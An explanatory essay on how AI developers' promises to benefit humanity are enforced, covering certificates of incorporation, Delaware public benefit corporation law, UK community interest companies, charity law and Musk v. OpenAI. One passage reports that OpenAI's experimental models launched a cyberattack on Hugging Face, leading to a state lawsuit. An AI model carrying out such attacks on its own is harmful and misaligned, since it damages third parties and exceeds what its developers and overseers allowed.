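# How promises to benefit humanity can be made checkable and enforceable

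## Why a promise to benefit humanity is hard to enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, have each promised in writing to build AI for the benefit of humanity. Businesses rarely make promises that broad, but enforcing them is an old problem. Charities serve "the poor" or "the sick", trustees manage money for people not yet born, and governments sign treaties on behalf of whole populations. In each case, someone owes a duty to a group so large or loosely defined that no member has an obvious right to complain. The promise's value to the group depends a good deal on its wording and on the document it appears in.

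### What the developers promised, and where

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The mission has legal weight because it is in a certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document of a US corporation, which directors must follow. It appears in the certificates of both the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. *An Open Letter*, part of Not For Private Gain's campaign against OpenAI's restructuring plans, notes that the nonprofit's certificate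 contrasts the mission with "the private gain of any person". In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to have the same mission in Article III of the business's certificate. This was one of the undertakings it gave California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the restructuring.

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 policy document, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. The sentence is one of the weakest commitments for the business, although it sounds like the firmest. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as a description of its principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that another Charter commitment, to stop competing with a safer rival and help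 it, would legally bind the company only if it were added to the certificate. The same reasoning applies to the sentence about humanity. The nonprofit's directors, however, owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, the mission and its "public beneficiaries" under a clause in the memorandum.

OpenAI also describes its mission on the tax forms that US charities file each year, and that description has changed. For 2022 it reported a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity remained. A nonprofit scholar writing in Claims Journal reads the deletion as a sign that profit now ranks above safety, but one form may be too little evidence for that. The software developer Simon Willison compared the filings and found that OpenAI had added "safely" to that phrase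 only in 2022, although earlier versions mentioned safe AI technology elsewhere. Changes to the certificate matter more, because it sets the mission that the tax form only reports.

Anthropic's certificate also commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The 2021 certificate gave the aim as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, repeats the current purpose and states that directors must balance it against investors' financial interests. Those investors have included the general public since the shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026).

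Google DeepMind says on its website, "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its parent company, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of three developers' legal structures. Alphabet's directors have no stated public benefit to weigh against profit, and corporate law gives nobody outside the company a right based on DeepMind's mission statement. Google displayed a similar motto, "Don't Be Evil", much more prominently in its 2004 prospectus. That motto was not legally binding either, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

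### Eight billion beneficiaries

Humanity is the extreme case of a diffuse beneficiary, a group so large or undefined that no member has a clear right to act for it. Individuals also have little financial reason to sue. If a developer broke its promise and left the world $80 billion worse off, the loss spread evenly over eight billion people would be ten dollars each, far less than the cost of a lawyer.

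A person who sued a company for breaking a promise to benefit humanity would probably not get far. Standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, generally requires a personal injury, and US federal courts turn away plaintiffs whose only grievance is one they share with everybody else. Class actions let one person sue for many, but only where the members have much the same claim, and people's interests in AI differ. A patient with an incurable disease may want the fastest possible research and accept some danger, while a translator who is losing work may want slower, more cautious research. People not yet born have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe but no say in the decisions. Whatever a company decides, it can nearly always point to some part of humanity that gained.

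The traditional way around this problem is to make an official responsible for enforcement. In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. A charitable trust has a public purpose instead of a named beneficiary, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general, a US state's chief law officer, who also supervises nonprofits such as OpenAI's. The Delaware Department of Justice states in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Anthropic is not a charity, so this way of enforcing its promise is largely unavailable.

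People who do not hold that office have also tried to act. Elon Musk, who helped to found and fund OpenAI, sued it for breach of charitable trust. In May 2026 a jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claim, as Fortune reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The passages of their suit quoted in the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) concern unsafe products and do not mention any company's mission.

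The California attorney general, who does have the power to enforce a charity's purpose, also sued that month and left the mission aside. His case concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental models launched in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. One plausible reason for this choice is that a judge can decide whether OpenAI misled and endangered people without deciding what benefits humanity.

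### Six questions to ask of any promise

An ordinary bank loan is a useful comparison because it has none of these problems. The lender often adds a covenant, a condition the borrower must meet for as long as the loan lasts, such as "keep debt below three times earnings". The answers to six questions show why that promise is easy to enforce.

1. **Who owes the duty?** The borrower, a single named company.
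2. **What exactly is owed?** A ratio below three, with definitions of debt and earnings in the contract. A borrower with $280 million of debt and $100 million of earnings has a ratio of 2.8 and has kept its word. If earnings slip to $90 million the ratio is 3.1 and the borrower is in breach, although it has not borrowed another dollar.
3. **Who can see?** The bank, because the borrower must send it accounts every quarter.
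4. **Who can act?** The bank, on its own behalf and with its own money at stake.
5. **What follows a breach?** The bank can demand repayment, or charge for overlooking the matter.
6. **Who can change the promise?** The borrower and the bank, and only together.

OpenAI's mission is a fair comparison because it has the strongest legal basis of the three. The nonprofit's directors have a duty of loyalty to the mission, while the business's directors must balance it against other interests in most matters. Most of these directors sit on both boards.

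It is hard to pin down what a company owes when it promises to "ensure" that AGI "benefits all of humanity." No company can ensure how AGI turns out, since a competitor's system might do the damage. "Benefits all of humanity" could mean that every person ends up better off, that total gains exceed total losses, or merely that everyone can use the product. It is also unclear what alternative the benefit should be measured against. If the alternative is a world in which a less careful rival builds AGI first, a company that thinks poorly of its rivals can count winning the race as a benefit in itself, and almost any conduct would satisfy the promise.

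OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but it writes the report itself. The attorneys general can act on a breach, but it is unclear what would follow, because the memorandum between the California Attorney General and OpenAI names a court for disputes and sets no penalty. Changing the mission of the business requires the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general, who can object in court but whose consent the memorandum does not require. Humanity has no say in the decision, whereas a bank could veto a change to a promise made to it.

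### A court's check and an observer's check

A checkable commitment is a promise precise enough that an outsider with the right information can tell whether the promisor kept it. It is legally checkable if a court could decide whether it was kept, and operationally checkable if an observer could measure whether it was kept. The loan covenant is both, but many promises are only one or the other.

When OpenAI Group's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A court could rule on whether they had broken this rule, since judges regularly infer motives from emails and sworn testimony. An outside observer has nothing to measure, because a breach would lie in the directors' reasoning. Observers also don't know which decisions the rule covers. In its review of the arrangement's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026)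 complained that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Some of the best evidence so far came from the Musk trial, where Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

The reverse case is easy to construct. Suppose a developer announces on its website that it will spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research. Anybody with access to the usage logs could check the figure to a decimal place. But nobody gave the developer anything in return for the announcement, so there is no contract, and a member of the public who discovered that the true share was a twentieth could not sue on the promise itself. (Laws against misleading the public are another matter.)

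Some of OpenAI's undertakings pass both tests. The memorandum gave it a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Anyone can check whether it has done so, and the attorney general can go to court if it misses the deadline. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*.

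### The case for vague wording

There are decent reasons to hesitate before concluding that a developer should make only precise promises, even though they are much easier to enforce.

A promise to benefit humanity through AI is hard to enforce mainly because nobody drafting it knows what the technology will look like when the promise has to be kept. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's original purpose in 2015 was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. That commitment would have been easy to check. By the time of the Charter, though, the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and its models can now carry out cyberattacks on their own. A binding duty to publish everything would oblige OpenAI to release the methods behind those models. The Charter left the details of its stop-and-assist commitment to "case-by-case agreements", presumably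 because OpenAI could not know who the other project would be or what help it would need.

Vague wording also leaves room for good-faith judgment, which matters most when a danger turns up that nobody thought to measure. For example, the memorandum deliberately lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, so its members can act if they think the tests missed something.

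A checkable promise can also be gamed. A borrower close to its limit has an incentive to postpone repairs, or to argue that this quarter's losses do not count as losses, which keeps the ratio under three while the business gets weaker. OpenAI's appointment of a second independent director is a milder case. *OpenAI Report Card* judged that the company had met the minimum requirement but missed the intent, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. A promise to run the nonprofit independently would have been harder to check, but also harder to satisfy with one appointment.

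All of this assumes that whoever defines the vague terms is honest and has some distance from the outcome. Lévesque thinks this has already proved false, and that the big developers all end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom ABC News quoted on Anthropic's listing, worries about a Silicon Valley bubble in which people really believe their work is good for humanity. Even directors who sincerely believe this could drift far from the public's interest without acting in bad faith.

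Vague legal standards can become clear when courts apply them to many cases. Drivers and doctors know roughly what "reasonable care" requires because courts have applied the phrase to many thousands of accidents. That depends on a steady stream of injured people with standing to sue, which a promise to benefit all of humanity does not produce. Musk's suit was a rare chance for a court to work out what OpenAI's purpose requires, but it ended because of a missed deadline. Until another case gets further, the directors who owe the duty will mostly decide what "benefits all of humanity" means.

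## Public benefit corporations and their duty to balance

The directors of OpenAI Group and Anthropic get much of their discretion over the mission from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form the state's General Assembly created in 2013. The form suits founders who want investors' money without a duty to put investors first. A PBC states its promise to the public in its founding document, but stockholders hold nearly all the power to enforce it.

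### What the statute requires

A company becomes a PBC through its certificate of incorporation, which must identify it as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders as stockholders. The definition doesn't limit how broad the benefit can be. A company could commit to teaching adults in Wilmington to read, and an outsider could check its progress by counting how many had learned. Anthropic's benefit, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good, also qualifies as specific, though it is harder to check.

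Directors must then balance that benefit with the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. The statute sets no weights or order of priority. Suppose the directors of an AI developer learn that three more months of safety testing would cost $500 million in sales. They could order the tests for the sake of the mission, or release the model on schedule, reasoning that stockholders deserve a return and the revenue will pay for later safety research. Either decision could count as a balance. A board would be in breach if it never considered the mission, but probably not if it considered the mission and gave it little weight.

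Section 365 also protects directors who make these decisions. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, the director has no personal conflict of interest, and the choice is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can usually vote on whether to delay a product without losing this protection.

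A director who fails to balance but has no conflict of interest will usually pay no damages. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless a PBC's certificate provides otherwise, the law does not treat this director's failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith. Before 2020 a PBC had to write this protection into its certificate, but since then every PBC has had it by default.

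### The price of a lawsuit

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. For companies listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so the $2 million figure applies to those with a market value above $100 million.

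At a private company the size of OpenAI, a 2% stake is worth billions of dollars. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (ABC News, 2026), so the threshold was about $17 billion. In September it was considering a private funding round at up to $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), which would raise the threshold to up to $30 billion. Employees with a few million dollars of stock each could not realistically pool that much. The most likely plaintiffs are OpenAI's own nonprofit, which already controls the company, and Microsoft, which held about 27% after the 2025 restructuring and has little obvious reason to sue to make OpenAI give more weight to humanity's interests.

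Anthropic was in much the same position until it listed. It was worth $965 billion as a private company (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), so a plaintiff needed about $19 billion of stock. Its shares closed their first day of trading at $97, for a total value of $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Two percent of that would be $26 billion, but plaintiffs now need only $2 million of stock, or 20,619 shares at the closing price. A thousand people with 21 shares each could sue together.

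Listing therefore cut the value of the stock needed to sue by a factor of almost 10,000, a gain in accountability for a company whose critics mostly worry about stock market pressure. An advocacy group could afford that much stock, but buying it after a reckless release would normally be too late, because a stockholder who sues on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision in question. Any damages would go to the company, and a plaintiff who won an order for the company to slow down might see the value of the shares fall.

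The people the company has promised to benefit are in an even weaker position. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. A patient waiting for an AI-designed drug has no claim under this statute, and neither does a town whose water supply a model helped to poison, though the town could still sue for its injuries under ordinary law. Directors must weigh these people's interests, but they cannot enforce that duty unless they also own stock.

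The PBC statute does not mention an attorney general, although *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) describes attorneys general as overseeing both nonprofits and PBCs. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any corporation that abuses its powers, but that remedy is drastic and has little to do with balancing. The attorneys general have influence over OpenAI because a charity controls the business and because OpenAI signed the restructuring agreements.

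### One ruling in thirteen years

The first Delaware decision to directly address what the directors of a PBC owe was the Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), issued on 29 July. It concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, was running short of cash in early 2025. Its two largest lenders offered a $20 million rescue that would raise their stake from roughly 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026) by Morris Nichols, the law firm that represented one of the lenders. A special committee of the board negotiated the deal. Other stockholders then sued the committee's members for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

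When the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because seeking only the best price would be incompatible with balancing three sets of interests. He dismissed the claims under the protection in section 365. The stockholders had mainly complained that the committee did not look hard enough for other offers, and had not challenged its balancing as a whole. Cook also interpreted the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as ruling out only waste, roughly a deal so one-sided that it amounts to giving company assets away. The clearest account of the reasoning is Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. They conclude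 that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, also advised Anthropic on its listing.

When an ordinary company is sold, judges also examine whether the directors acted reasonably, a stricter test than they apply to everyday business decisions. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that the court left open whether PBCs should face a modified version of that test, which it called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. The court indicated only that the committee's process would have passed such a test.

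The plaintiffs in the MPower case were investors with financial complaints, and nobody argued that the company had neglected the students it was meant to serve. The duty to consider the stated benefit has therefore never been directly tested in a Delaware judgment. One trial court decision about a small student lender is weak evidence of how judges would treat a trillion-dollar AI company accused of endangering the public.

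According to the law firm Akerman, the court repeatedly faulted the stockholders for not getting the company's books and records before suing, which suggests that a future plaintiff would need them. Delaware lets stockholders demand these records, although a 2025 amendment mostly limits access to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations. Akerman advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three sets of interests. Boards that do this will leave better evidence of whether they discussed the mission, but they will be writing those minutes with a lawsuit in mind.

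### Benefit enforcement proceedings

Most other states with a similar form call it a benefit corporation and base their laws on a common model. The model requires a company to pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, and allows it to add specific benefits. It also creates a type of lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that the company or its directors have failed to pursue these benefits.

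California's rule is more generous to plaintiffs than Delaware's. Under *Corporations Code section 14623*, the company itself can bring a proceeding, and so can any director, any shareholder with even a single share, or anyone who owns at least 5% of a parent company, acting on the company's behalf. Indiana's rule, in the Indiana Code's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* (2026), is closer to Delaware's because shareholders need 2% of a class of stock.

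The California statute also lets anyone else named in the company's articles or bylaws sue. This could help when the beneficiaries are diffuse. A hospital software company could name a patients' association, and a mining company could name the council of the nearest town, and either group could then go to court without owning a share. But the law does not require a company to name anyone, and a board has an obvious reason not to invite lawsuits. OpenAI Group and Anthropic also can't use this provision, because they are Delaware corporations.

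Remedies are limited even for those who can sue. A California benefit corporation is not liable for damages for failing to create a public benefit. A court can order it to comply, and can make it pay the plaintiff's legal costs if the failure was unjustified. Maine Revised Statutes' *Right of action* and Vermont Statutes' *Right of action* both prevent anyone who does not qualify for the special proceeding from bringing the same complaint in another form. Decided cases are extremely rare, if there are any, and shareholders have little reason to sue when winning brings only a court order and perhaps some legal fees.

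### Leaving the form

A company can drop its public benefit the same way it adopted it, by amending its certificate. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve a company's conversion into a PBC or out of one. The legislature removed both requirements in 2020. Under the ordinary rule that now applies, the board proposes the amendment and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. A company can still write a higher threshold into its certificate.

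The reform made public benefit corporation status more attractive to established companies. Veeva Systems, a listed software developer, converted in 2021. But the reform also made the status easier to give up. A proposal to abandon the public benefit with 60% of the votes in favor would have failed in 2019 but would pass today.

The same reform narrowed the right to sue. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) had allowed stockholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit. The current wording bars any action to enforce the balancing duty, including one brought in a stockholder's own name, unless the plaintiffs meet the threshold.

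Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a general duty to have a positive effect on society and the environment. It had given up that status by May 2024, but few people outside the company knew until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. Delaware's 2020 reform did not apply to xAI, because Nevada follows the model law, which requires a two-thirds vote to give up the status. Even that higher threshold is a weak safeguard in a private company where a founder and a few investors hold most of the votes. The public, which xAI had promised to benefit, had no vote on the change, no right to be told of it and no way to challenge it in court.

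Anthropic's public stockholders could not block such a change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. That would be enough to approve an exit under Delaware's default rule, unless Anthropic's certificate sets a higher threshold. The board would have to propose the exit first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the directors, so in practice the outcome depends heavily on the trustees. At OpenAI Group, the nonprofit must approve any change to the mission.

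### Does the discretion help the mission?

Founders who choose to form a public benefit corporation usually say they want protection from stockholders. An ordinary Delaware company can run into trouble if it openly puts another goal ahead of its stockholders. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense at the classified-ads website Craigslist, whose two controlling stockholders wanted to preserve its public-service culture. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not adopt a policy that openly rejected increasing the company's value for stockholders.

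Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above the company's estimated worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have taken the forum into account. The court in *Drakes Landing* strengthened this argument by confirming that PBC directors need not sell to the highest bidder.

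Except when the company is being sold, a conventional AI developer could do most of what a PBC can do, as long as its directors explained their decisions in terms of long-run value. Courts already defer to ordinary directors on most business decisions, and a board that delays a product for safety can nearly always argue that an accident would cost stockholders more.

Critics object that directors can also use this discretion to favor profit over the public benefit. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company and well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely", letting a company look virtuous while it carries on as usual. He also worries that boards assess their own success in reports to shareholders and can use competing aims to excuse almost any decision. Delaware law requires a PBC to report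 its progress to stockholders only every two years and does not require it to publish the report.

Both sides describe the same feature, and neither has much evidence from court. Whether the discretion serves the public depends largely on who appoints the directors and what those people want. If investors choose the board, it probably won't use its freedom to put the mission first when doing so is expensive. If people with no financial stake choose the board, the protection in section 365 becomes valuable, because investors will struggle to overturn a costly decision in court. An outsider cannot tell from the corporate form alone which kind of board a company has.

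### The UK community interest company

The British community interest company, or CIC, allows much less discretion than a Delaware PBC. Parliament created the form in 2004 for social enterprises such as community shops, arts venues and local transport services. A CIC can trade, borrow and in some cases pay dividends, but it is subject to three constraints that a PBC is not.

- **A community interest test.** A reasonable person must be able to think that the company's activities benefit the community, or a section of it. An official regulator applies the test when the company registers, and the company must go on meeting it. An outsider's view counts here, whereas a PBC's directors judge their own balance.
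- **An asset lock.** The company cannot hand its assets to its owners. It must use them for the community, sell them at full market value, or pass them to a charity or another company with the same lock. A CIC with shares can pay out at most 35% of its distributable profits as dividends, so one with £100,000 available could pay private investors no more than £35,000. If it closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus stays locked.
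- **A regulator with powers to intervene.** The Regulator of Community Interest Companies can investigate a company, order an audit, and appoint or remove directors. It can also put in a manager, take control of property, sue in the company's name or ask a court to wind it up.

Leaving the form is also much harder. A CIC's shareholders cannot vote to turn it into an ordinary company, however large the majority, so it could not quietly make the change that xAI made. It can become a charity or a registered society (a form that cooperatives often use), or dissolve.

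The community still cannot sue, but anyone can complain to the regulator, which can act without owning a share. The regulator rarely uses its strongest powers. The 2004 Act limits their use to what is necessary to maintain confidence in the form, and the regulator has described its approach as "light touch" from the start. By the early 2020s there were more than 20,000 CICs, far too many for a small office to inspect closely, so it relies heavily on complaints and on the report each company must file every year. It generally leaves directors to settle complaints that are really quarrels between them. The asset lock does more to protect the community day to day, because it removes most of the reward for abandoning the community.

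The lock also makes a CIC a poor fit for a company that needs tens of billions of dollars. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic accept large losses now because their shares might be worth far more later. A CIC could offer its shareholders only a small part of that gain, and a charity could offer none.

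## Charity law and the public officer who enforces it

Unlike a public benefit corporation, a charity has a public official who can go to court over its purpose without owning a share. English attorneys general were already enforcing charitable trusts on the Crown's behalf when judges ruled that any non-charitable trust needs somebody who can enforce it.

### The Bishop of Durham's money

At the start of the nineteenth century Ann Cracherode left the residue of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on the "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The bishop wanted nothing for himself and was ready to carry out her wishes. Her next of kin sued, and in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) Sir William Grant held that the trust failed and the money was theirs. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision in 1805.

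Grant's reason was that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". A trust differs from a gift because a judge can make the trustee carry it out. The judge can do this only if someone is entitled to complain and the purpose is clear enough to tell a proper payment from an improper one. Cracherode's will met neither condition. If the bishop had spent the money on a banquet for his friends, that might have counted as liberality, and nobody would have had the right to object.

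The trust would have survived if she had written "charity". That word had a legal meaning, which judges had built up from a list of good causes in a statute of 1601, including relief of the poor, schools and the repair of bridges. The Crown, through its attorney general, acted for the public that charities serve, so somebody could complain if a trust was not carried out. American states adopted both the legal meaning and enforcement by an attorney general, which is why a gift for medical research can last for centuries although no patient has a right to any of it. Many states now also allow non-charitable purpose trusts, such as the one that elects most of Anthropic's directors, but those need their own enforcer.

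OpenAI's mission is about as vague as Cracherode's will, but a charity holds it, so it has an official enforcer.

### Who else may sue

An attorney general can miss a breach or decide not to pursue it. Until 1964, no one else in California could sue when that happened. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a few trustees of a Los Angeles college sue their colleagues for turning it into a conventional medical school. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case against OpenAI, explained the decision in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). She wrote that the *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but that trustees are few and already responsible for the charity.

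Directors are the best-placed private enforcers because they can see the records and their right to sue is clear, but their colleagues can vote them off the board. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who sues and then loses her seat may continue the case, so she needs to file while she is still on the board.

An outsider can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. The relator usually pays for the case, which helps an office with a small budget, but the attorney general keeps control of it and can refuse permission. In England, two residents of the area a local charity serves may also sue over it, but only if the Charity Commission or a judge agrees.

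Courts also hear suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity. The residents of an almshouse facing closure might qualify, because there are few of them and they would lose their homes. Nobody would have a special interest in OpenAI just because it promises to benefit all of humanity.

Courts disagree most about whether donors can sue. In a 2005 California case, a foundation had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms of the gift. The foundation sued, claiming that UCLA had failed to hire anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court of appeal disagreed.

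Philip Pinkert sued Schwab over the fees it deducted from his donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants. In 2022 the federal appeals court rejected his suit because he had kept a right to advise on grants but no right over the fees. Unlike the UCLA donor, he had no gift terms to rely on. A donor who wants to enforce a charity's mission should therefore put the conditions in writing before giving.

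### Updating an outdated purpose

A charitable purpose that lasts for centuries will sometimes go out of date. Charity law handles this with cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A court must first find that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or, in many states, wasteful. It can then redirect the gift to something close to what the donor wanted, and the attorney general takes part on the public's behalf.

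Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery ended while his will was still before the courts, and in 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to an organization that helped freed people.

A court will not change the terms of a charitable gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares for charity in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares rose in value from about $10 million to several hundred million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A court refused in 1986 because there was still charitable work to do in Marin.

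Cy-près weakens the argument that promises should be vague because a precise one will trap a developer when the technology changes. Suppose a donor had given OpenAI $10 million in 2016 on condition that it publish all the research the money paid for. By 2026 some of that research might help people carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI could ask a court to vary the condition, and the nearest substitute might be to publish the safety findings in full and show the rest to vetted researchers. The promise could stay checkable, and the court rather than OpenAI would decide how far to loosen it.

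Charities that are corporations, as OpenAI's nonprofit is, can usually amend their own purposes without going through cy-près, but California courts have limited what these charities can do with assets they already hold. In 1977 a court stopped the corporation that owned Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles from leasing out the hospital and spending the rent on neighborhood clinics. The corporation's founding document listed wider charitable aims, and the clinics would have served the poor, but the court held that the corporation had a duty to keep running a hospital.

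### How much benefit is enough

An official who can sue still needs a standard to apply, and judges have been reluctant to supply a precise one. Most leading private schools in England are charities, which must benefit the public. In 2008 the Charity Commission, the regulator, issued guidance on what that meant for charities that charge high fees. The following year it found that two of the first five schools it assessed were doing too little for children whose parents could not pay.

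The schools' trade body challenged the guidance in *Independent Schools Council v Charity Commission* (2011). The Upper Tribunal agreed with the regulator that a school which shut out the poor altogether could not be a charity, and that it had to offer them more than a token benefit. It held that the school's trustees could decide what to provide above that minimum, so the regulator had been wrong to ask whether the provision was "reasonable" in its own view. The regulator had to withdraw part of the guidance.

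A school with 600 pupils and no free places would fail this test, and one with a single half-price place would probably fail too. A school with twenty free places might well pass, and then nobody could require it to offer sixty. The tribunal accepted that people disagreed about whether private schools should be charities at all, and left that question to politicians. They answered part of it in January 2025, when the government began charging value added tax on private school fees but let the schools remain charities.

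An AI developer whose nonprofit had to "benefit all of humanity" could expect similar treatment. A court might act if the company served only its investors, but it would be very unlikely to rule that free access for 100 million people was too little and 200 million was enough. The public would have an enforceable minimum, and the directors would decide what to do beyond it. Even that minimum is more than the stockholders of a public benefit corporation can easily secure.

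### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the first serious attempt by a donor to enforce an AI developer's mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office space and quarterly payments of $5 million. Most of the money reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. That September, Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in his private notes that if they were "doing b-corp" three months after such a commitment, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and "substantially all"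 of its intellectual property there. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, but the cap was above $250 billion.

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the charity into a closed, profit-seeking business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He also asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 because it was a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust at all, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she accepted that spending the public's money on a nonprofit's conversion would cause irreparable harm, as Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported, and she put that claim on a fast track. California's attorney general declined to join the suit in April 2025.

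OpenAI's main defense before trial was that Musk had no right to sue. The 1959 version of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, barred donors from enforcing a charitable trust, but the current version allows them to. Gonzalez Rogers followed the current version. Although the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, she also applied California's statute on who may sue, because the nonprofit's main office and assets and the alleged breach were in California.

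Relying on Pinkert's defeat, OpenAI (2025) also argued that Musk had not made the cash donations himself because they came from the funds. The judge pointed out that Musk, unlike Pinkert, was suing over the right he had kept to recommend grants, and that he had used it to send money to OpenAI. A ruling against him would have made a great many charitable gifts unenforceable.

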